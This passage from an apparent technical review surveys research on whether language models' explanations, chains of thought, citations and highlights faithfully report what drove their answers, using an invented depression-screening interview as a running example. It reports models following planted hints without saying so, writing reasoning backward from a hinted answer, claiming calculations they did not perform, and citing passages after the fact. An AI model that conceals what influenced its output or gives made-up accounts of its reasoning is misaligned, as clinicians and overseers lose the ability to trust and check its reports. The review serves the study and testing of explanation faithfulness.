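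The planted-cue test shows an omission from an explanation more clearly than deletion does, because redundant evidence can hide the effect of a deletion. When a planted cue changes the answer, the cue is the only difference between the two inputs, and the tester knows in advance which answer it favours.

The test can't show how faithful a model's ordinary explanations are, because it counts only cases in which an artificial cue changed the answer, and most inputs contain no such cue. A model's explanations might omit planted hints but accurately report which symptoms it relied on. Another model's explanations might always mention a receptionist's opinion but leave out the interviewer's question about therapy, even if that question also affected the answer. An explanation that mentions the cue can still be wrong about the other evidence behind the answer.

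### Rates by model and type of cue

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) made this test well known. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as worked examples whose correct answers followed a positional pattern. These features systematically changed models' answers to hard reasoning problems, but the chains of thought never mentioned them.

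In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues applied the test to models trained to reason at length. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length does not indicate completeness. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

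Young then tried the same six types of hint on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 exam and science questions. One type, which moved a wrong option to the top of the list, changed too few answers for a comparison. Two automatic methods judged the chains of thought for the other five:

| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and a panel of models |
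|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods' results differ most for the professor cue. The keyword search accepted any chain of thought that mentioned the professor's belief, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the reasoning depended on it. A chain of thought that mentions the belief and then presents the same answer as independently reached would pass the keyword search but could fail Claude Sonnet 4's check.

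With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, models' overall acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. Rates also varied by hint within the same model. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged the grader hint 96.4% of the time and the professor hint 24.2%. DeepSeek-R1's overall rate was 74.8%, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a broader standard for acknowledgement and possible changes to the model. Acknowledgement rates therefore depend on the combination of model, cue and judge, and can't be carried over to a screening task.

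Whether a reader learns about the hint also depends on which text they see. In a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress what they have recognised, but the prompt asked them only to select an answer, so many of the final texts may have contained little explanation of any kind. Either way, a clinician who receives only the final text would not learn about the hint.

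### Whether an omission makes an explanation unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue against relying on planted cues alone, because an explanation has to leave out most of the model's computation and a missing cue may only show that the explanation is incomplete. They first reproduced the usual result in three small models, two from the Llama 3 family and Gemma 3 4B, where at least 80% of the chains of thought failed to mention a hint that had changed the answer.

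They then sampled many explanations for each question. A model that leaves out the hint only for brevity should mention it in some of them. When the hint came from a professor, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma but below 50% for the two Llama models. When the hint was in metadata or visual markers, extra samples barely raised that chance for any of the three.

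The 90% could arise even if most explanations omitted the hint. If each explanation independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, at least one of 16 would do so 89% of the time. A clinician normally receives only one explanation, which would then usually omit the hint.

A second experiment separated a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the written reasoning. The researchers gave each model the question without the hint and a chain of thought that the model had written under the hint's influence without mentioning the hint. The hinted answer became more probable for all three models, so the written reasoning had carried part of the hint's influence and wasn't just a justification added afterwards.

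This supports a limited defence of such explanations, namely that the stated reasons can be real causes of the answer even though they omit the cue that prompted them. Zaman and Srivastava also report that their automatic judge detected acknowledgements poorly, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. Their comparisons with other faithfulness tests gave similar results when they kept only explanations with none of the hint's words.

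### Planted cues in medical questions

Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MedOmni-45°*, planted seven types of cue in 1,804 medical questions and tested seven models, all now old. GPT-4o and o4-mini-high resisted the cues better than the open models, by about 10 percentage points. o4-mini-high often gave no reasoning to examine. GPT-4o's explanations acknowledged the cues only 20 to 30% of the time, compared with up to 84% for QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. So a model that resists cues better does not necessarily acknowledge them more often. Reminders of the model's own earlier answer were among the cues acknowledged least, below 10% of the time on average, which agrees with Young's ranking.

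*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models are stronger than GPT-4o but well behind the leading models of late 2026. The first three experiments used the same 100 medical exam questions.

#### Redacting the evidence

For each question, the model gave up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers blacked out one quotation at a time and asked again. Only 10 to 12% of the redactions changed the answer.

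Redundant evidence could explain much of this. In the paper's example, the researchers blacked out "recurrent bacterial infections" in a description of a baby boy, but the next sentence still mentioned that he had been in hospital several times with bacterial infections. The experiment also didn't compare these redactions with random ones.

Afolabi and colleagues put more weight on another result. Redaction corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made correct ones wrong (31% compared with 5% for GPT-5), which they consider likely evidence of unfaithful reasoning. However, GPT-5 got only 8 in 100 questions wrong, so redaction made more answers wrong than it corrected (about 4.6 compared with 2.5 per 100 questions). Wrong answers may also have been less stable than correct ones, as they seemed to be in the study by Bolla and colleagues.

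#### Answer position

The second experiment used a cue like one of Turpin's. The models saw three worked examples, all with the correct answer at position B, and then answered a new question. When the correct answer was at another position, they chose B only 1 to 2% of the time. None of the explanations mentioned position, but position mostly hadn't influenced the answers.

Gemini may be an exception. It answered 97% of the questions correctly when the answer wasn't B, but only 80% when it was. It might have been avoiding a fourth B in a row, which would be an unacknowledged influence in the opposite direction to the one the researchers were looking for.

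#### Wrong hints

In the third experiment, the researchers added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" and asked for two to four sentences of reasoning with the answer. When the hint was wrong, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted answer | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
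| GPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

When the hint was wrong, Claude chose the hinted answer 80% of the time, whether or not its explanation mentioned the hint. When the hint was correct, it changed between 9 and 14 answers per model, and the researchers detected no acknowledgement of it from any of the three models, including Claude.

With 100 questions, the differences in how often the models followed the hint could be due to chance. The 95% interval for GPT-5's rate of 74% is 65 to 82%. The difference between Claude's acknowledgement rate and the other two models' rates is far too large to be due to chance.

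The acknowledgement rates are lower limits, because the detector searched for expressions such as "based on the hint" and could miss other wordings. The cue was also unusually blunt, and it came from the person asking the question, so a model could have treated it as a request to argue for B. Following the cue would then be less alarming, but the explanations would still give medical reasons for an answer that came from the cue.

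#### Ratings by physicians and laypeople

The fourth experiment used no planted cues. The three models replied to 30 posts from r/AskDocs, an online forum where people ask doctors medical questions. Five physicians rated qualities such as accuracy, completeness and potential harm, and ten laypeople rated how clear, useful and trustworthy the replies were. The physicians scored GPT-5 highest on accuracy and completeness, while the laypeople rated all three models about equally. The GPT-5 replies that the physicians rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for the laypeople to understand.

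The panels were small, and agreement within each was only moderate. The ratings also measure the quality and plausibility of medical advice, not its faithfulness.

### Citations added after the answer

Many systems retrieve documents to answer a question and cite them in the answer. These citations are a kind of highlight, because they mark passages as the basis for statements. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful only if the passage also helped to produce it. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can correctly cite a passage that confirms this without having used the passage.

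Some systems write an answer before searching for passages that support it, so their citations can't reflect how the answer came about, however accurate they are. Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that reads the passages before it answers, which gives its citations a better chance of being faithful. But it still writes an answer without citations before writing a version with them.

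The researchers gave it real search questions with five passages from Wikipedia. They took a short statement that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and added the bare words to the end of a passage that the model hadn't cited for it. Then they asked the question again. In 63 to 70% of cases, the new answer contained the same statement, and they checked whether the model now cited the altered passage for it:

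| Passage that received the added words | Cited for the statement |
|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% |
| A passage the model had considered relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The model had already produced these statements without the added words, so Wallat and colleagues conclude that it often generates an answer first and then finds text that matches it. The 57% covers citations of passages that the researchers had altered so that the model would cite them, so it does not estimate how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

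More charitably, if a passage about large penguins ends with the words "Emperor penguin", a model might reasonably take them as support and use them the second time. This would fit the much lower rate for random passages. The researchers call the test preliminary because it assumes that the added words don't change how the model reaches its answer. Checking that assumption would require examining the model's internal activity.

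A screening model that writes its highlights after its label could likewise choose phrases only because they match the label.

### Whether stronger models make the test useless

Planted cues can test a model's explanations only when the model follows them. If stronger models follow crude hints less often, the test will have fewer usable cases, as happened with answer position in the experiment by Afolabi and colleagues. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls this the vanishing signal problem and proposes simulatability as a measure that should keep working as models improve. It also quotes Anthropic's admission in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 documentation that the company lacked "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

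Newer results suggest that the signal remains. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) hid a wrong answer as a hint in the metadata around science questions. They tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each on 60 questions that the model answered correctly at least half the time. Every model followed the hint more often than chance would explain, often without mentioning it.

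The effect varied greatly between models. GPT-5.5 chose the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint 38 percentage points more often than it chose that answer without a hint. For gpt-oss-120b, the difference was 3 points, or about two questions, which is too few to support a useful rate. So the objection holds for some models, but the clearest omissions came from one of the strongest models in the study.

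When the models had to calculate the hint, most of them rarely followed it without mentioning it, because they generally couldn't do the calculation without writing it down. This wouldn't help with the therapy question, which a model can react to without calculating anything.

Dhoot and colleagues also tested OLMo 3, whose developers published versions from successive stages of training. The version trained on example responses followed hints most often but also acknowledged them most often. Its explanations sometimes reached the correct answer, noted that the hint disagreed and then explicitly deferred to the hint. After the next stage, which trained it on preferences between responses, the model followed fewer hints but more often presented the hinted answer as its own conclusion, a change that the rate of following hints alone would not reveal.

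#### Subtler cues

Another way to answer the objection is to use cues that strong models still respond to. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The input also revealed the user's leanings, either in a summary or through raw material such as emails and browsing history. The answers matched the user's side in 43 to 58% of cases, depending on how the input revealed those leanings.

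In all 15 models, the chain of thought was less likely to say that the model was deciding to suit the user when the model had to infer the preference from raw material, or when the information came from a tool instead of the user's message. Telling the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information didn't reliably help. It narrowed the gap between tools and messages in seven models, but in four of those, this was mainly because the models more often matched a preference from a message without saying so.

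These figures are weaker evidence of omission than those from wrong hints. Each question had two sides, so an answer could match the user's preference by coincidence, and there would then be no influence for the explanation to omit. The researchers kept only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue, which reduced this problem but couldn't eliminate it. If inferred preferences have less influence, more matches will be coincidences, which would also lower the rate of acknowledgement.

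In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for influences that nobody had specified in advance. A language model read sample job, loan and university applications and suggested attributes that might affect the decision. For each attribute, it wrote two versions of many applications, one with the attribute and one without it or with its opposite. The researchers then tested whether one version received favorable decisions more often overall, and whether the explanations cited the attribute in more than 30% of the responses where the decision differed between versions.

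Planted cues had small but statistically significant effects on the decisions of models including GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Sonnet 4. Across 2,500 loan applications, adding a sentence that indicated a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. When the decision changed, only 12.4% of its responses cited religion. In one pair of responses, the model called the applicant's debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern when it rejected the application, but said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio when it approved the loan.

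This design is closer to the therapy question than a line that gives away the answer, and large samples let researchers detect influences too weak to show up in 100 questions. But they can learn little from it about any one explanation. The researchers ran each version only once, so random variation, rather than religion, could have changed some of the decisions, and in those cases the explanation was right not to mention religion.

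## Comparing explanations with the model's internal activity

In most of the tests so far, researchers change the text and observe the model's output. With access to the model's internals, they can also measure how strongly each word affected the label and compare the result with the phrases the model highlighted. They can also look for concepts that aren't in the text, such as a diagnosis the model inferred before answering.

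Most of this work requires either a model with downloadable weights or help from the model's developer, so most of the experiments below used small open models.

### The dispute over attention

A model's attention weights are sometimes used as highlights because the model already computes them. Jain and Wallace argued against this use in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). In the small networks they tested, attention often agreed poorly with other measures of importance, and very different weights could produce almost the same prediction. Serrano and Smith found that the largest weights often did not identify what a prediction depended on. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights for one text at a time and left the rest of the model unchanged, so a trained model might never produce the altered weights. They added that attention could still offer one plausible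 explanation among several. Neither side settled the matter, and attention needs testing like other attribution methods.

### Comparing influence on the answer and on the explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, start from a simple requirement. If an explanation reports what mattered for the answer, the same parts of the input should influence both. Their measure, CC-SHAP, checks this in four steps:

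1. Calculate a Shapley value $\phi_j$ for the influence of each input token $j$ on the answer. The exact calculation needs $2^p$ masked versions of a text with $p$ tokens, so CC-SHAP uses a random sample of $2p+1$.
2. Divide each value by the total size of all the values, so that results from different outputs are comparable:

$$r_j = \frac{\phi_j}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}$$

3. Do the same for every token of the explanation, and average the results to get each input token's influence on the explanation as a whole.
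4. Calculate the cosine similarity between the two patterns, with $a_j$ for influence on the answer and $e_j$ for influence on the explanation:

$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_j a_j e_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j e_j^2}}$$

A score of 1 means that the two patterns match, 0 means that they are unrelated, and −1 means that they are opposite. In the invented screening case, the patterns might look like this:

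| Part of the interview | Influence on "refer" | Influence on the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you still go to therapy now?" | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| "awake by four most mornings" | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| "don't enjoy it now" | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| "worn out by noon" | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The score would be 0.42, and the table would show the tester where the mismatch lies. In the real tests, eleven models, all from 2023 or earlier, judged whether one sentence followed from another and then explained their answers. Their average scores were much lower, ranging from −0.11 for Llama 2 7B to 0.18 for the chat version of Mistral 7B. Chat versions usually scored higher than base versions, and size made no clear difference.

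A high CC-SHAP score doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation, because the method compares which words influenced the label and the explanation without checking what the explanation says about them. Suppose the therapy question caused the model both to output "refer" and to start listing symptoms. The question would strongly influence both, so CC-SHAP could be close to 1 even though the explanation never mentions therapy. The method also relies on masked texts, which have the problems described earlier, and it would need about 4,000 of them for a 2,000-token interview.

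### Self-consistency or faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that most tests of faithfulness, including those that insert words or plant cues, measure only self-consistency, which is whether a model's outputs fit together when the input changes. A faithful explanation has to pass such a test, but an unfaithful one could pass too, because a model might produce its answers and explanations by separate internal processes that happen to agree. Parcalabescu and Frank apply the same objection to CC-SHAP.

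They also ran the existing tests on the same models, which nobody had done before, and the verdicts diverged widely. These are the shares of explanations that passed on the sentence pairs:

| Test | An explanation passes if | Llama 2 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted cue | the answer stays the same or the explanation mentions the cue | 1% | 100% |
| Chain of thought reworded | the answer stays the same | 47% | 100% |
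| Mistake added to the chain of thought | the answer changes | 58% | 0% |
| Chain of thought replaced with dots | the answer changes | 57% | 0% |

GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, hardly reacts to any of these changes. It therefore passes every test in which the answer should stay the same and fails every test in which it should change, and these results reveal little about its explanations.

The objection is strongest when an explanation describes the model's method. If two methods always give the same answer, changing the input can't show which one the model used. A highlight is only meant to identify the words in the input that drove the output, and a screening service can test that directly by changing those words and seeing whether the output changes. The service can therefore learn a lot about its highlights without a full account of the model's internals.

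### Testing attribution methods on known cases

If a model's own highlights differ from those of an attribution method, the attribution method may be wrong. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, built cases that can reveal this. They took facts that a model already knew, such as that the football club Newport County has its headquarters in Newport, and gave the model passages with different answers, such as Ankara. If the model then answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage, whereas if it answers "Newport", it used its memory.

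| Scenario | What the model reads | What the highlights should reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | A passage that places the club in Ankara | Whether the model used the passage or its memory |
| Irrelevant | A passage about a wrestling company in Santiago | Whether the model used the passage or its memory |
| Double-conflicting | One passage that places the club in Ankara and one that places it in Calgary | Which passage the model used |
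| Mixed | The Santiago passage and the Ankara passage | Which passage the model used |

Sun and colleagues compared four attribution methods on GPT-2 XL, two Pythia models and two Qwen 2.5 models, none larger than 7 billion parameters:

- **Occlusion** puts a blank in place of each token in turn.
- **Integrated gradients** starts from a blank text and moves its numerical representation towards the real text in ten steps. At each step, it measures how sensitive the answer's score is to each token, and it combines the results.
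- **Attention** uses the weights of one influential attention head in the model's last layer. An attention head is a component that carries information from some positions in the text to others.
- **MechLight**, the researchers' own method, searches the heads in every layer for the one that did most to produce this answer instead of its rival.

When the model answers "Ankara", MechLight gives each head $h$ the score

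$$S_h = \text{score}_h(\text{Ankara}) - \text{score}_h(\text{Newport})$$

where $\text{score}_h$ is the head's direct contribution to the model's score for that word. It selects the head with the highest $S_h$ and highlights the words to which that head paid most attention.

The first two columns of results show how much of the uncertainty about the model's source the top five highlights removed. A score of 100% would mean that the highlights always revealed the source. The last column averages 1/rank, where rank is the position each method gave the answer word when the model had copied it from a single conflicting passage. A score of 0.33 corresponds roughly to third place.

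| Method | Passage or memory (conflicting) | Which of two passages | Ranking of the answer word |
|---|---|---|---|
| MechLight | 16.5% | 24.9% | 0.345 |
| Occlusion | 19.8% | 17.9% | 0.175 |
| Integrated gradients | about 9% | lower than occlusion | 0.310 |
| Attention | about 9% | lower than occlusion | 0.147 |

MechLight was the best method overall. Occlusion was slightly better at distinguishing use of the passage from use of memory in the conflicting scenario, but its results varied far more between models and datasets, and MechLight did better in the irrelevant scenario. Integrated gradients was nearly as good as MechLight at finding the word "Ankara" once the model had copied it. But it ranked the passage's words about equally high whether the model had used the passage or its memory, so its highlights barely showed which one the model had used. This surprised the researchers because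 integrated gradients and attention had both scored well on deletion tests.

Even MechLight left at least three quarters of the uncertainty in these comparisons unresolved. All four methods became less accurate as the passages grew longer. With two long passages, occlusion and integrated gradients tended to favour the later one, while MechLight and attention favoured the earlier one, and swapping the passages didn't remove the pattern. The models may cause part of this bias, since they can also be sensitive to position. In a screening interview, highlights that cluster near the end could therefore reflect the attribution method as much as the patient's answers.

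MechLight may also suit these questions better than it would suit screening. The answer word was always in the passage, so a head that copied it would attend to it. In screening, the word "refer" doesn't occur in the interview, and the evidence for it may be spread over many answers and heads. The researchers add that later layers can cancel what one head contributes, and that high attention to a word doesn't prove the word had an effect.

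Highlights computed by an attribution method therefore need testing, just as self-explanations do. Before using such a method to judge a model's own highlights, a tester should check the method on inputs where the source of the answer is known.

### Looking for an explanation's concepts inside the model

In *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) use a second model, Qwen3-32B, to list the concepts that an explanation gives as reasons. They then look for those concepts in the internal activity that produced the answer.

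Their first task used questions with a hidden middle step, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from. If the model answered "Sweden" and explained that Ingmar Bergman directed the film, the researchers looked for Bergman in the model's internal activity at the end of the film's title. They did this with Patchscopes, a tool that uses a model to translate such activity into words. If Bergman appeared in any of the layers they examined, they counted the explanation as faithful.

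| Model | Questions answered correctly | Faithful explanations of correct answers | Faithful explanations of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 7.1% | 48.4% | 57.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.6% | 60.8% | 55.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22.3% | 68.8% | 60.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.2% | 51.1% | 32.6% |

When the models answered correctly, the researchers found the true middle step inside them only 48 to 65% of the time. A model may have learned a direct link between *Persona* and Sweden. An explanation that mentions Bergman would then be correct about the film without describing how the model reached its answer. Patchscopes may also have missed some concepts that were present in the models.

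For classification, Bhan and colleagues used a stronger test, which removes a concept from the model's internal activity. To find the concept's direction, they averaged the activity over texts that contain the concept and subtracted the average over texts that don't. They then subtracted increasing amounts of this direction from the model's activity as it classified a text, and measured how the probability of its label changed. The faithfulness score is the share of concepts in the explanation whose removal had an effect. (As written, the paper's formula counts concepts whose removal makes the label more probable, presumably because of a sign error.) For correct predictions, Gemma 2 9B scored 96% on news articles but only 56% on legal clauses, while Mistral 7B scored 87% on news articles and 95% on legal clauses, so the results don't transfer from one kind of text to another.

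In the invented screening case, a tester could collect interviews with and without early waking, calculate the direction for early waking in the model's internal activity, and see whether removing that direction lowers the probability of "refer". This would avoid the broken sentences that deleting words leaves. However, the score covers only the concepts that the explanation mentions. If early waking had a small effect and the therapy question a large one, an explanation that gave only early waking would still score 100%. To detect the omission, the tester would have to suspect the therapy question and calculate its direction too.

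Finding a concept inside a model, as in the *Persona* test, is much weaker evidence that the model uses it than changing the output by removing it. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 short patient cases and messages, 144 of which involved a hazard such as an overdose or suicide risk. The model flagged only 65 of the hazards, but a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, separated hazardous from harmless cases almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.98. They also found 3,695 internal features associated with hazards, but setting the top 20 to the levels typical of detected hazards didn't correct any of the misses.

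The AUC probably overstates how much information about hazards the model's internal activity contained. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that only told the two sources apart would reach an AUC of about 0.83. Even so, the study shows why a tester shouldn't call an explanation faithful just because a probe can find its concepts in that activity.

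### Tracing the steps to an answer

Researchers use circuit tracing to try to follow a model's computation directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers replaced part of Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features that are easier to interpret, and mapped which features activated which others on the way to an answer. Because the map describes the replacement model, they tested it by suppressing features in the original model and checking whether its output changed as the map predicted. Shen's concept probe also used internal features, but to build a new predictor rather than trace an existing one.

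This work revealed the mismatch between Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 and its internal activity. One group of features represented a sum near 92, and another represented a sum ending in 5. The researchers found the same features in the conversation where Claude described carrying the 1. Its explanation correctly includes a step for 6 and 9 but leaves out the rough estimate. Both methods give 95, so a test that compared only inputs and outputs could easily have missed the difference.

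Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but it separately developed its own method of adding. The same could happen in depression screening, where a model may have learned to explain its classifications from the many textbook accounts of depression in its training data, but learned to classify interviews in some other way.

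Anthropic describes a clearer failure on harder math problems. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of it. When given a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards and wrote intermediate steps that led to the hinted result.

A medical example was more encouraging. The researchers described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked Claude which one other symptom to check for, and it answered "visual disturbances". When they traced the model's internal activity, they found features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt hadn't mentioned. The pregnancy and the blood pressure had activated these features most strongly.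 When the researchers suppressed them, Claude's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits the other diagnosis active inside the model, a bile or gallbladder disorder.

Preeclampsia was therefore a real step towards the answer, but no phrase in the prompt contained it, so a list of highlights couldn't have included it and deleting phrases wouldn't have isolated it. After giving its answer, Claude wrote that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia. Its explanation was faithful in this respect, even though it came after the answer.

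These are selected successes. The researchers estimate that their maps gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe the medical cases as simple, with textbook symptoms. In another case, Claude's suggested question for a breathless man with swollen ankles was about chest pain, and its written reasons began with acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. The features for that condition were active and contributed to the answer, but they received only weak input from the listed symptoms, so the map didn't show why they were active.

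### Clinical text

Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reviewed ways of evaluating clinical reasoning up to October 2026 and found that faithfulness was the least covered. They found one clinical study that removed reasoning steps to see whether the answer changed, the experiment on multiple-choice questions by Afolabi and colleagues. They found none that intervened on a model's internal activity to test its reasoning, or that compared its internal reasoning with its written reasoning. One reviewer screened the literature and kept no complete record of the searches, so the review may have missed some work.

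A few studies come close to comparing explanations with a model's internal activity. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a thesis on models that detect suicidal thoughts in text, used sparse autoencoders to examine how the models represent topics. It warns that these tools only approximate a model's internal structure and may not recover the features the model uses.

In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) tested eleven open Qwen and Gemma models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on hospital discharge summaries. Professional coders had already assigned each summary a diagnosis code, which the researchers used to calculate an internal direction for each of 17 broad disease groups. They asked the models to name the disease group and added the direction for the correct group to the models' internal activity. This raised the probability of the correct answer by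 4 to 8 percentage points in the five Qwen-based models but by 2 points or less in the six Gemma models. Random directions did about as well in two of the Gemma models.

The groups are much too broad for screening, since a single group covers depression, anxiety disorders and schizophrenia. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also didn't compare the directions with the reasons the models gave for their diagnoses.

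## Systems built so that the highlights drive the prediction

The tests so far check highlights after a model has made its prediction. Some developers instead build select-then-predict systems, in which a selector reads the full text and chooses phrases to highlight, and a classifier predicts the label from those phrases alone. Others keep an ordinary language model and train it to highlight the words that affect its output.

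### From joint to separate training

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained a selector and a classifier together on beer reviews with star ratings. Nobody told the selector which words mattered. Training minimised this cost:

$$\text{cost} = \text{prediction error} + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

Here $z_t$ is 1 if the selector keeps word $t$ and 0 if it drops it. The second term penalises long selections and the third penalises scattered ones. For the beer reviews, $\lambda_2$ was twice $\lambda_1$, so the penalty was $7\lambda_1$ for keeping three neighbouring words and $15\lambda_1$ for keeping three separate ones.

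To predict the rating for a beer's appearance, the selector kept 14% of the words, and 96.3% of these came from sentences that people had marked as about appearance. The figure for an attention-based model's highlights was 80.6%. These percentages measure plausibility, while the case for faithfulness rests on the system's design, because the classifier received only the selected words.

Joint training is unstable. The selector either keeps a word or drops it, so training has to try out random selections and reinforce those that work. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, rebuilt the design with BERT and found that its F1 score on sentences from film reviews ranged from 0.47 to 0.84, depending only on the random numbers used in training. Their alternative, FRESH, trains the parts separately:

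1. A support model learns the task from full texts, and an attribution method scores the importance of each word to it.
2. An extractor keeps the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring unbroken passage, up to a fixed share of the text.
3. A new classifier learns the task from these extracts and sees only extracts when in use.

The importance scores don't have to be faithful to the support model, because that model doesn't make the final prediction. Bad scores make the final classifier less accurate, but it still can't use anything outside the extract. These are the F1 scores for the best version of each design:

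| Task | Share of text kept | Full text | Joint training | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Results of medical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Sentiment of long film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Questions about a passage | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

FRESH lost almost no accuracy on long film reviews, but this may be due more to repetition in the reviews than to the selector. Jain and colleagues showed people an unbroken passage making up 30% of a review. They identified the sentiment 92% of the time when FRESH chose the passage and 84% of the time when it was chosen at random. Short texts have less repetition, and FRESH nearly doubled the error on single sentences.

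The loss in accuracy also depends on the attribution method. In *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023), a FRESH classifier that used DeepLift scored 97.1 on Yelp reviews, slightly above the 96.9 for full texts. Deletion tests are a poor guide to choosing a method, since they test the original model and FRESH trains a new one. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) found no clear overall link between a method's scores on two such tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and the performance of a FRESH classifier trained on its highlights.

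### How the selector can decide the label

The design can be written as two steps, with $g$ for the selector and $f$ for the classifier:

$$z = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\text{the words of } x \text{ that } z \text{ keeps})$$

The classifier is guaranteed to use only the selected words. But the selector reads all of $x$, so the rest of the text can still affect the label by changing the selection. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH can't readily explain why it selected a particular extract.

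Suppose a screening service uses this design on the invented interview, in which the woman says both that work is all right and that she is worn out by noon. The selector has learned that the interviewer's question about therapy goes with depression:

| Interview | Phrase the selector passes on | Output |
|---|---|---|
| With the therapy question | "worn out by noon" | refer |
| Without the therapy question | "Work is all right" | no referral |

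The therapy question determined the referral, even though the classifier never sees it and responds sensibly to each phrase. A clinician who saw only the highlight could not know that the question had affected the result.

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use the term "dominant selector" for a selector that decides the label itself before choosing which words to highlight. In their example, a reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed by its length. A selector trained to imitate people's highlights might choose "negative" because of the word "Iran" but pass the word "disappointed" to the predictor, which people would accept as a reason.

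The selector can also encode the label in its choice of which words to keep, which has been called a Trojan explanation. For example, it might keep words from the start of an interview for "refer" and from the end for "no referral". The classifier could then learn to ignore what the words mean. Joint training doesn't discourage this, since the loss depends only on the final error and the shape of the selection.

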